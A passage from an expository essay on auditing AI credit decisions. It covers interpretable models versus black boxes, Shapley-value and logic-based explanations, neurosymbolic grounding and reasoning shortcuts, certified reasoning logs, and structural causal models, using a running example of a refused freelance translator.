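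The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. After tuning, the EBM scored 1292, compared with 919 for linear models, 1489 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost and 1532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM means winning about four comparisons in five. Foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. In the September 2026 standings in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular has 1747 points and the best CatBoost entry has 1394. Elo scores depend on which methods are included, so scores from different tables are not comparable. By November, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the foundation models LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular were ahead of over a hundred other entries.

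Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another, but not by how much. *TabTune* (2025) found foundation models 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, and stronger models have appeared since. If a lender with 100,000 applications a year gave up three percentage points of accuracy for readability, it would make 3,000 more wrong decisions a year.

The accuracy gap can disappear on a particular dataset. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how well ten models could identify people who had had a heart attack from 442,067 responses to an American health survey. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who did not. All ten scored about 0.89, but two of the columns recorded a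 diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may well be consequences of the heart attack. Removing those columns lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the largest remaining difference between any two models, which was 0.0045. The EBM scored 0.843 and the better of two foundation models scored 0.844. Newer foundation models have since overtaken both of those tested, so the result may not hold for today's best models.

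A lender also can't know in advance which readable method to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no questions, such as whether to refuse credit. A lender that tries only one readable method and finds it less accurate than boosted trees therefore hasn't shown that readable methods in general are less accurate.

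So Rudin is right that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, but this does not happen consistently enough to support a general rule. The milder of her two policy proposals therefore suits this evidence better. The stronger one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. An auditor would then know how much accuracy the lender gained by choosing the black box. Some developers are also trying to combine black boxes with readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model. People can read these curves, but not the network that produces them.

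Readable models are much harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little out of context, and no short rule about pixels can define "tumour". Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage here and proposes giving them a readable last step. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. People can follow the addition, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and nobody can read why it scores two heads as similar. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the final answer, have a similar limitation.

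Whether a readable model is practical therefore depends largely on whether somebody can turn the input into meaningful columns. The lender's software can count the payers and the months with income in a bank statement, and a scorecard can use those counts. The software would struggle to extract similar columns from a letter explaining why the translator earned nothing in August.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

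Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. If each misclassifies 3% of applicants and none of their errors overlap, they can disagree on as many as 6% of applicants. If each is wrong roughly a third of the time, as in the Florida data, they could disagree on as many as two thirds of cases.

The Florida rule lists do disagree. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS produced a list equivalent or very similar to the one above. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors therefore depends on which tenth of the records the researchers left out. Angelino and colleagues also learned a list from age and priors alone, with comparable accuracy. It predicts no new charge for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, for whom the longer lists predict one.

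The models may also disagree on some cases in the health survey. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, despite nearly equal scores. Training may explain part of this difference, since the researchers gave extra weight to heart-attack cases for every model except the foundation models.

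Such a collection of about equally good models is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that accurate, readable models are common because when a great many models fit the data well, some of them are probably simple. She also sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

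The choice between two equally accurate scorecards can determine whether an applicant is refused. If one counts months with income and the other counts clients, a translator with many clients but few months of income may fail the first and pass the second. Reading only the scorecard that the lender chose does not reveal this. An auditor who wants to know whether the refusal was justified needs a record of the alternatives and the reasons for the choice. Without that record, the auditor could train several comparable models and count how many would refuse the translator.

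### Whether people catch errors in a model they can see

Researchers seldom check how people use readable models. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks and found few with human subjects. One of the most careful tests of a simple model, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered its hypotheses in advance.

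The participants, all recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from the presentation.

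In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

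The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, which had 800 people, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd floor plan.

The participants were laypeople working on one task with one kind of model, so auditors might do better. The researchers did better themselves when they designed the one-bedroom apartment, having read the formula and noticed how heavily it weighted bathrooms. An auditor can also study a model beforehand to find where it is likely to fail. A loan officer working through a queue of applications is more like the participants, and may benefit more from a warning about unusual cases than from seeing the formula.

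### Shapley values

If nobody can read the model, one option is to require that its explanations obey axioms. Feature attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and the best known of them use Shapley values, which come from game theory. They rely on a function v(S), the average output when only the facts in a set S have this applicant's values and the other facts vary as they do in some comparison population. Four axioms restrict how a method may divide the credit:

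- Efficiency: the shares add up to this applicant's output minus the average output.
- Symmetry: two facts that always contribute the same amount to v get the same share.
- Dummy: a fact that never changes v gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each fact's share is the sum of its shares in both.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one division satisfies all four axioms. His proof breaks v into simple parts, each of which equals a fixed amount c when every fact in some group is known and zero otherwise. In each part, facts outside the group get nothing, by the dummy axiom, and facts inside it share c equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Each fact's total must then be the sum of its shares across the parts, by additivity. The same division can be calculated directly by revealing the facts one by one and averaging how much each changes v over all possible orders.

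The lender's rule refuses an applicant when income is unstable and debts exceed 40%. If a refusal counts as 1 and any other result as 0, and each condition holds independently for half of all applicants, the average output is 1/4. The translator meets both conditions. The average rises to 1/2 when one of these facts is known and to 1 when both are.

| Order of revealing | Unstable income adds | High debts add |
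|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Debts, then income | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The shares add up to 3/4, which is 1 minus the average of 1/4, as efficiency requires.

Suppose the explanation also includes a fact that the rule does not use, that the translator is self-employed, and that in the lender's records the self-employed are exactly the applicants with unstable income. Revealing self-employment then also reveals unstable income. It adds 1/4 in the two of six orders where it comes first, 1/2 in the one order where it comes after debts and before income, and nothing in the other three, so its share is (2 × 1/4 + 1/2) ÷ 6 = 1/6. Unstable income now also gets 1/6, and debts get 5/12. A lender could therefore appear to penalise self-employment even though its rule does not use it.

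This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v rather than to the rule, and self-employment changes v by carrying information about income. The analyst could instead compute v by drawing the unknown facts independently of the known ones, which would give self-employment zero. But this means running the model on applicants who do not exist in the records, such as a self-employed person with a stable income, and a neural network's outputs for them may be meaningless. Both versions satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms do not determine which one to use.

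### What attributions reveal about changes

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if something in her file were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot be relied on to answer this. The family includes SHAP, the usual software implementation of Shapley values, and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

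attribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Both methods are complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a network scores applicants for approval on one feature, their number of clients. It gives 0.2 to an applicant with no clients, the baseline, and 0.6 to one with five. Completeness fixes the attribution of "five clients" at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution is the same whether a sixth client would raise the score or, because the score peaks at four clients, lower it.

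The theorem extends this to models with many features. Imagine an auditor who sees only a feature's attribution and has to judge which of two behaviours the model shows near this case, say a rising or a falling score. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising one behaviour and specificity the probability of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

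specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip already achieves equality. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and bends the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent versions, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Linear models do not meet the second assumption, and attributions describe them correctly.

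A worst-case theorem does not show whether networks trained on real data behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained could do better, but on images every method was close to chance.

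Their remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model as often as necessary. This also produces the kind of information that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested giving to applicants. Rudin objects that many different changes may reverse a decision, and that the lender does not know which is easiest for the applicant. This makes the answers less useful as advice, but each one still accurately describes the model.

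### Sets of facts that force the decision

Logic-based explanations identify sufficient sets of facts instead of assigning each fact a share of the decision. A set of facts in a file is sufficient if every possible file that contains them gets the same decision. It is minimal if removing any fact would make it insufficient. The only minimal sufficient set for the translator's refusal is her unstable income and her ratio above 40%.

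Minimal sufficient sets can conflict with Shapley values. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and half of all applicants are bankrupt, independently of their income and debts. The translator's unstable income and high debts are enough for refusal, so the fact that she is not bankrupt belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Yet that fact has a Shapley value of −5/24, because knowing that someone is not bankrupt makes refusal less likely when their income or debts are unknown. Unstable income and high debts get 7/24 each. The negative value correctly describes the comparison population, but learning it would not help the translator.

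Sufficient sets can be hard to check because every possible file that shares the set's facts must get the same decision, and the number of those files doubles with each yes-or-no fact outside the set. The check is easy for a decision tree, because a program only has to confirm that every path to a different decision contradicts one of the set's facts. For neural networks the check is coNP-complete. No known method is fast on every network, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Long rule lists can also be hard to check, even though a person can follow any single case through them.

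A program can find a minimal set by starting with all the facts in the file, removing one at a time, and putting it back if the remaining facts no longer suffice for the decision. This takes one check per fact, but the result may not be the smallest such set. Finding the smallest is NP-hard even for decision trees. With thousands of inputs, such as pixels, even the smallest set may be too large to be a useful explanation.

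"Every possible file" also includes files that could not occur, such as one for a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Excluding them makes the sufficient sets smaller, but it reintroduces the problem with self-employment. If the auditor tells the program that the self-employed are exactly the people with unstable income, then "self-employed, with a ratio above 40%" becomes a minimal sufficient set, even though the rule never uses self-employment.

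When a lender advertises that its explanations satisfy the Shapley axioms, an auditor learns that the shares follow consistent rules of division. The auditor still has to ask which comparison population the lender used and how it filled in the unknown facts, and can't infer from the shares how a change in the file would affect the decision. A proof that certain facts suffice for the decision is more useful, because it establishes that no change elsewhere in the file could have reversed it. Both kinds of explanation depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two models that give the same output for every input get the same explanations even if they work differently inside. Neither would show that the translator's 45% ratio came from an outdated register.

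## When a neural network supplies the facts that the rules use

An auditor can replay the lender's rule with a calculator, but the fact "stable income = no" comes from a neural network. Many systems need such a network because rules work on named facts, while most evidence arrives as text, scans or photographs. Developers can connect the network to the rules in several ways, and their choice determines how much of a decision the trace covers.

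### Four designs

A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed set of named concepts, such as "stable income" or "several payers", and computes its answer from those concepts alone, usually with a weighted sum. The network learns each concept from training examples that people have labeled. The trace contains the predicted concepts, their weights and the sum, but not how the network got from a bank statement to a concept. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) adds that the design depends on somebody choosing a suitable set of concepts and usually paying for the labels.

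DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, keeps the network's uncertainty. The network gives each possible fact a probability, and the program then computes

P(answer) = sum of P(combination of facts), over all combinations that lead to that answer

Suppose a network reads both of the lender's conditions from an applicant's file, gives each a probability of 70%, and treats them as independent.

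| Unstable income | High debts | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.49 | refuse |
| yes | no | 0.21 | no refusal |
| no | yes | 0.21 | no refusal |
| no | no | 0.09 | no refusal |

Refusal has a probability of 49%, so the system does not refuse. Two related designs, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning, first select the most likely facts and then apply the rule. They would accept both conditions here and refuse. The same network outputs and the same rule can lead to opposite decisions, so an auditor has to know which method the lender used. The trace of a DeepProbLog decision is the whole table rather than a single derivation. It covers everything from the probabilities onwards but does not show how the network arrived at 70%.

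Some developers use the rules only in training. The best-known method, the semantic loss, penalises the network in proportion to

−log(probability that the network gives to combinations the rules allow)

After training, the developers can discard the rules and let the network make the decision alone. This is fast, but it leaves no symbolic trace. On an unusual file, the network might output "stable income = yes" together with "refuse". Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the network is guaranteed to follow the rules only if the penalty for breaking them falls to exactly zero, and that even then it may break them on new cases. A lender could truthfully claim to have built its policy into such a system, even though an auditor would find no rule to replay.

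In another design, a large language model reads a contract or a letter and writes facts, and sometimes rules, in a formal language. A solver, a program that derives conclusions from such statements, then works out the answer. The trace covers every step from the written facts to the answer, but it does not establish that the document supports those facts. The model might even write the conclusion itself as a fact, and the solver would then derive it in a single step that is valid but provides no evidence for it.

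### Grounding and reasoning shortcuts

Grounding is the link between a symbol such as "stable income" and the thing in the world that people intend it to name. A programmer who writes "age" into a rule connects it to the applicant's date of birth by hand, but a neural network has to learn the connection. Labeling individual facts is expensive, so developers often train the network on final answers alone and rely on the rules to give the symbols their meaning. The rules may not be enough, because the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a misuse of symbols that still gives right answers in training.

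The standard illustration is digit addition. A system receives images of two handwritten digits, the training data contain only their sum, and the rule is ordinary addition. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The intended reading of the images fits both, and so does this one:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
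| The network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The sums come out as 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so every answer is right although the network misreads every digit. More training examples can correct this. An example with two images of a 5 and the sum 10 forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and then the first example fixes the 4. A further example, 5 + 3 = 8, fixes the other two digits.

If the training set contains all pairs of digits and the same network reads each image separately, no shortcut remains. Two images of a digit d have the sum 2d, so the network has to read each of them as d. But this depends on the rule. If the system reports only whether two binary digits differ, its answer will always be right even with a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, so more examples won't correct the network.

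Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition with even less guidance. Each example consists of three images, and the system is told only that the first two digits add up to the third, not what the sum is. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. If the examples cover all possible sums, the only other consistent reading is the correct one. Because 2 = 1 + 1, 3 = 2 + 1, and so on, the network must read any digit d as d times its reading of a 1. Its reading of a 9 cannot exceed 9, so it must read a 1 as either 0 or 1. A single labelled image of a 1 would rule out the all-zero reading.

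*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious example, in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that encodes pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. But for a street with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the trace would give "red light" as the reason. If somebody then reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road.

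Formal verification does not catch this mistake. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the network may have learned to use that symbol for something other than pedestrians. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which collects tasks for measuring this problem, lists verification among the uses that poor concepts undermine.

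Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are harmless where people need only accurate answers that comply with the rules, but an audit usually needs more than that. If the network has used the symbol "excessive debts" for irregular income, a refused applicant who is given that reason will collect evidence about their debts rather than their income.

### Why correct answers do not identify the intended meaning

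Let g be the true combination of facts in a case and β(g) the answer that the rules give for it. Let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. The system answers every training case correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The intended assignment of meanings, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, and every other assignment that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. If M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can output any of the M for each one, so that answer alone allows M^M assignments.

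The same reasoning applies to a network that reads both of the lender's conditions from one file and is trained only on past outcomes. One combination of facts leads to refusal and the other three do not, so 1 × 3³ = 27 mappings from the true facts to the facts the network reports reproduce every outcome, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More outcome data cannot narrow these down, since all 27 give the right outcome for every possible applicant.

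If one network judges income from a document that reveals nothing about debts, and another judges debts from a document that reveals nothing about income, they can fit the training data only by judging both as intended, provided that the data contain all four combinations of stable or unstable income and high or low debts. A network that mistook stable incomes for unstable ones would cause wrong refusals among applicants with high debts, and training would correct the error.

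Bank statements show both income and loan repayments. Suppose the lender's network learned "stable income" from past outcomes. The rule never refuses people with low debts, so nothing in training corrected the network's answers about them. If the lender later lowers its debt limit from 40% to 30%, the rule will begin to use those answers. The translator, whose true ratio is 35%, would be among the first affected.

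Developers can check for this problem before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that translates the rules and the available training combinations into a logical formula and estimates how many shortcuts satisfy it. A newer procedure checks whether the rules allow any shortcuts. An auditor could reasonably ask a lender for either result.

### Measured effects and remedies

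A system that learns shortcuts can fail to identify almost all of the intended concepts correctly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained DeepProbLog on two synthetic tasks and compared the concepts it learned with the true ones. They used the F1 score, which falls when a system misses true instances of a concept or reports false ones. Averaged over all concepts, DeepProbLog scored 4% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and 25% on Kand-Logic. Both tasks are benchmarks for studying shortcuts, and it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems.

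One labelled example per concept raised the scores to 96% and 94%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method represents each input as a point in an internal space and assigns it to the concept whose labelled examples are closest. This works if inputs that share a concept lie close together, as images of the same digit tend to do. Stable incomes may not cluster this way, because the bank statements of a pensioner and a translator with nine regular clients look very different. On real dashcam images, the method improved the concepts, but according to Marconato and colleagues, neither it nor ordinary concept labels removed all the shortcuts.

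Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a guarantee may require labels for every combination of facts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misuse symbols on the rest. Six yes-or-no facts have 64 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Where the input can be divided up, reading each fact separately avoids much of this labelling. Developers can also have a large pretrained model write the labels, but such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

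Another option is to train the same concepts on a second task, which requires a suitable task and a second set of answers. In the example with two sums, the system could also learn to report whether the first digit is larger than the second. This rules out the misreading in the table, which turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4. But a network that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both tasks right.

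People can also correct individual concepts. A loan officer who finds that the translator's income is stable can change "no" to "yes", and the rule immediately gives a new result. Developers can use the correction to retrain the network. Checking concepts takes staff time, and it works only if the officer understands the concept and compares it with the bank statements. Someone who checks only whether the final decisions look sensible will miss a shortcut, since the decisions are usually right even when the network uses one.

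Marconato and colleagues report that neurosymbolic systems are often very confident about concepts they have grounded badly. A method called bears aims to lower this confidence by training several networks, typically five to ten, and encouraging them to learn different shortcuts. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights, and another may classify red lights as pedestrians. Both stop the car and recognise green lights, but they disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so averaging their outputs gives low confidence for only those two concepts. People can then focus their labelling on them. The method does not remove the shortcuts, and it multiplies the computation needed for training. Agreement between the networks does not prove that a concept is grounded correctly, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

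A single network usually cannot express this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the concepts as independent. When there is one pedestrian, the network should ideally output "either a pedestrian or a red light, with equal probability". If it instead gives each a separate probability of 50%, applying the rule also gives a 25% chance that neither is there and the car may go. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with one network that fills in the concepts step by step, using those it has already filled in.

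### How errors accumulate across facts

Even without any shortcut, networks make ordinary mistakes, and a rule that uses many facts is exposed to all of them. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with one that uses six facts, each of which a network reads correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all six are correct is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

About 114 of every 1,000 files then contain at least one wrong fact, even if the rule is sound. With twenty facts per file, a third of the files would. To get all six facts right in 99% of files, the network would have to read each fact correctly about 99.8% of the time.

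The worst case is little different from the case of independent errors. If errors never occurred together, 88% of files would be free of them, compared with 98% if they always occurred together, for instance because a bad scan spoiled the whole file. The accuracy of each fact therefore does not determine the share of correct files, and an auditor has to measure that share on complete files. A wrong fact also does not always lead to a wrong decision. Under the lender's original rule, a mistake about income makes no difference to someone with low debts.

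### Checked reasoning over contracts and medical notes

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested how far checks can reduce such errors when a language model writes the facts. A gate checks each fact or if-then rule the model proposes and rejects any that have the wrong form or lack support in the source text. It also rejects facts that use words outside an approved vocabulary. The vocabulary excludes conclusions, so in a loan case the model could write "paid in ten of twelve months" but not "refuse". The system extracts the facts twice and abstains if the results disagree. Otherwise a deterministic program derives the answer and records the derivation in a certificate.

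The experiments used different combinations of these checks. One set of questions was about contracts, and another contained 1,100 medical calculations. Two language models, Seed and DeepSeek, took turns writing the facts.

| Test | Model | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Seed | 93.0% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Contracts | DeepSeek | 79.9% | 88.7% | 70.9% |
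| Medical | Seed | 78.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% |
| Medical | DeepSeek | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% |

Li and colleagues warn that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification. Around 12% of the answers about contracts and 5% to 7% of the medical answers were wrong, although all had passed the checks. The medical checks confirmed that a value had the right type and unit and that both extractions agreed. A blood test result from the wrong day could meet all these conditions.

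Rechecking the facts against the source helped somewhat. On the contract questions, Li and colleagues kept the model's extracted facts fixed and checked them against the text. With DeepSeek, this blocked 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived the comparison of two attempts, but also 51 correct answers. With Seed, it blocked more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128). The rechecker was also a language model and could repeat the original misreading.

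Most of the gain in accuracy came from the solver. On 240 legal questions that each required a chain of two to four rules, the best method without a solver got 87.9% right, and a solver with no additional checks got 98.8%. The version with a restricted vocabulary and two attempts got 97.1%, and its difference from 98.8% could easily be due to chance. That version answered 233 questions, all correctly, and left the other seven unanswered. These figures come from a model whose errors tended to differ between attempts. DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B tended to repeat their errors, and both did 7.9 percentage points worse with the full system than with the better of the methods without a solver.

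### What the log must contain

The medical results show why an auditor needs a record of abstentions. DeepSeek's 95.2% accuracy excludes the third of the questions that the system declined. Li and colleagues also tested a version that passed declined questions to the same model to answer without certification. This version answered 90.4% of all the questions correctly and may well be more useful, but a third of its answers carried no certificate. If the log doesn't separate certified from uncertified answers, a reader will assume that the system checked them all.

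For facts that come from a network, the lender's log would need entries like this one, with invented values:

```
fact:         stable income = no
confidence:   0.61
source:       bank statements, January–December, stored copy
evidence:     no incoming payments in August and December
produced by:  income network, version 14
checked by:   second reading, same network: agrees
abstained:    no
corrected by: nobody
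```

The source and evidence let the auditor judge whether the fact is true without understanding the network. Here, the auditor might see nine regular clients in the other ten months and conclude that "no" is wrong. The evidence line does not show what the network relied on, which could still have been the layout of the statements. The confidence figure would show that this was a close call, but only if the lender has tested that about 61% of the answers the network gives with 61% confidence are correct. The "checked by" line shows that the second reading was a weak check, since the same network did it and would probably repeat its mistake.

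Li and colleagues recommend that legal and medical applications show the source evidence, identify the checker and state whether the system abstained. In their own experiments, they did not store a complete certificate for every question in every test. Stan and colleagues include the path through the rules, any violated constraints and links to the versions in use among the minimum records. Rombach and colleagues would also record whether a source document was still valid, since an accurate quotation from an outdated procedure can lead to a wrong decision.

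The network's confidence can also determine who decides a case. Rombach and colleagues propose sending a case to a person whenever the network's classification is very uncertain, even if the task normally counts as low-risk. One way to detect this uncertainty is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If the set for the translator contained both "yes" and "no", a loan officer would have to read her statements. The 95% is an average over applicants and assumes that new applicants resemble those on whom the lender calibrated the method.

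### The case for neurosymbolic design

Supporters of these designs do not rest their case on readable traces alone. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that combining learning with formal reasoning "is not a niche approach within AI" and that many leading systems already do it. They compare systems on four scales:

- Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching inside a network to formal inference.
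- Assurances run from a network trained without stated requirements to one that meets its requirements by design.
- Interfacing concerns the representations that people and the system share, from a network's internal numbers to symbols with an exact meaning.
- Learning covers how far a system relies on data, on knowledge that people supply, or on both, including systems that revise their own rules.

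The scales help show that a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, produces proofs that Lean can check, so its assurances are strong. Users can supply new lemmas, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma of its own. The lender's system is similarly uneven, because staff can change the rule at will but get only a "yes" or "no" from the network. Chiatti and colleagues classify existing systems rather than compare how well people can audit them, so their paper is better evidence that these designs are common than that they make decisions easier to check.

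*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes "generative interpretability" as a way to make models auditable. Explanations added afterwards come too late for AI agents whose actions cannot be undone, so Yang wants the computation itself to expose intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without extra tools. Changing the value at a checkpoint must also change everything computed from it. In Yang's example, a system handling a customer's refund request has a checkpoint at the refund amount, where a person or a program can inspect and correct the figure before any money moves.

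A concept bottleneck has only one readable layer. Yang argues that one is too few to locate an error in a computation with many steps, and that making the whole network readable would reduce its capacity too much. As a compromise, Yang proposes several readable checkpoints with ordinary neural computation between them. The lender's "stable income" already works like one of these checkpoints, since changing it to "yes" is certain to cancel the refusal. But Yang accepts that an opaque computation still produces the value at each checkpoint, and the guarantee that an override will work does not show whether that value is grounded.

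Yang also concedes that most such systems have a small network and handle one narrow task. A general version would need a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge. The Cyc project began writing one by hand in the 1980s but never reached that breadth. There is also no general method for connecting the parts or deciding which knowledge belongs in rules and which in a network. Chiatti and colleagues add that verifying neural networks often depends on simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation. When a language model calls external tools, an early mistake in choosing a tool can affect every later step.

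The symbolic part can also require a lot of computation. DeepProbLog's sum doubles in length with every additional yes-or-no fact, and exact calculation belongs to a class of counting problems, called #P-hard, for which nobody knows a generally fast method. Programs can often compile the rules into a compact circuit and reuse it for every case, but for some rules the circuit becomes exponentially large. Marra and colleagues nevertheless reject the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. Some approximate methods calculate a range guaranteed to contain the answer and can stop early, for example once they have shown that the probability of refusal lies between 62% and 66%. The lender's two conditions need only four terms, but a benefits agency with forty uncertain facts per claim would face about a trillion combinations and would have to record which approximation it used.

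## Causal models of decisions and their effects

A trace records what a system did with one file, but many complaints also depend on what would have happened if something had been different. The translator may ask whether the lender would have approved her loan if her debt figure had been correct, whether two more clients would have been enough for approval, or whether she would have repaid the loan. Answering these questions requires a causal model, and an auditor can be much surer of some answers than of others.

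### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

In a structural causal model, equations compute each variable from its causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, also include the probabilities of the unobserved factors in the definition. The model's causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. A small model of freelancers with the translator's recorded debts might look like this:

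```
clients = U₁
income  = 300 × clients + U₂
ratio   = 1,350 ÷ income
```

U₂ covers everything else that affects monthly income, and its average is zero. To keep the example short, we assume the network outputs "stable income = no" in every version of the file below, so only the 40% limit matters.

An intervention, written do(clients = 11), replaces the equation for clients with the value 11 and leaves the other equations alone. A counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular case. For the translator, who has nine clients and earns €3,000, the calculation takes three steps:

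1. Infer the unobserved factors. U₂ = 3,000 − 300 × 9 = 300, perhaps because she translates patents, which pay well.
2. Change the cause. Set clients to 11.
3. Recompute. Her income becomes 300 × 11 + 300 = €3,600 and her ratio 37.5%, so the lender does not refuse.

The first step makes the answer specific to her. An average freelancer with eleven clients earns €3,300 and, with the same debts, would have a ratio of 40.9% and be refused. Often the file is compatible with several values of the unobserved factors, in which case the first step gives each value a probability and the third step gives a probability of refusal.

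### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, distinguishes three levels of causal question: seeing (what one fact indicates about another), doing (what an intervention would cause), and imagining (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people get.

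| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of those who did not take it and died, how many would have survived with it? | 2% |

The drug looks beneficial in the records, but giving it to everyone would be disastrous. The doctors are not to blame for the deaths of untreated patients, since almost none of those patients would have lived with the drug. All three conclusions come from the same equations, which are known only because the example is invented. A real auditor would not know them.

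### Rerunning the software and modelling the world

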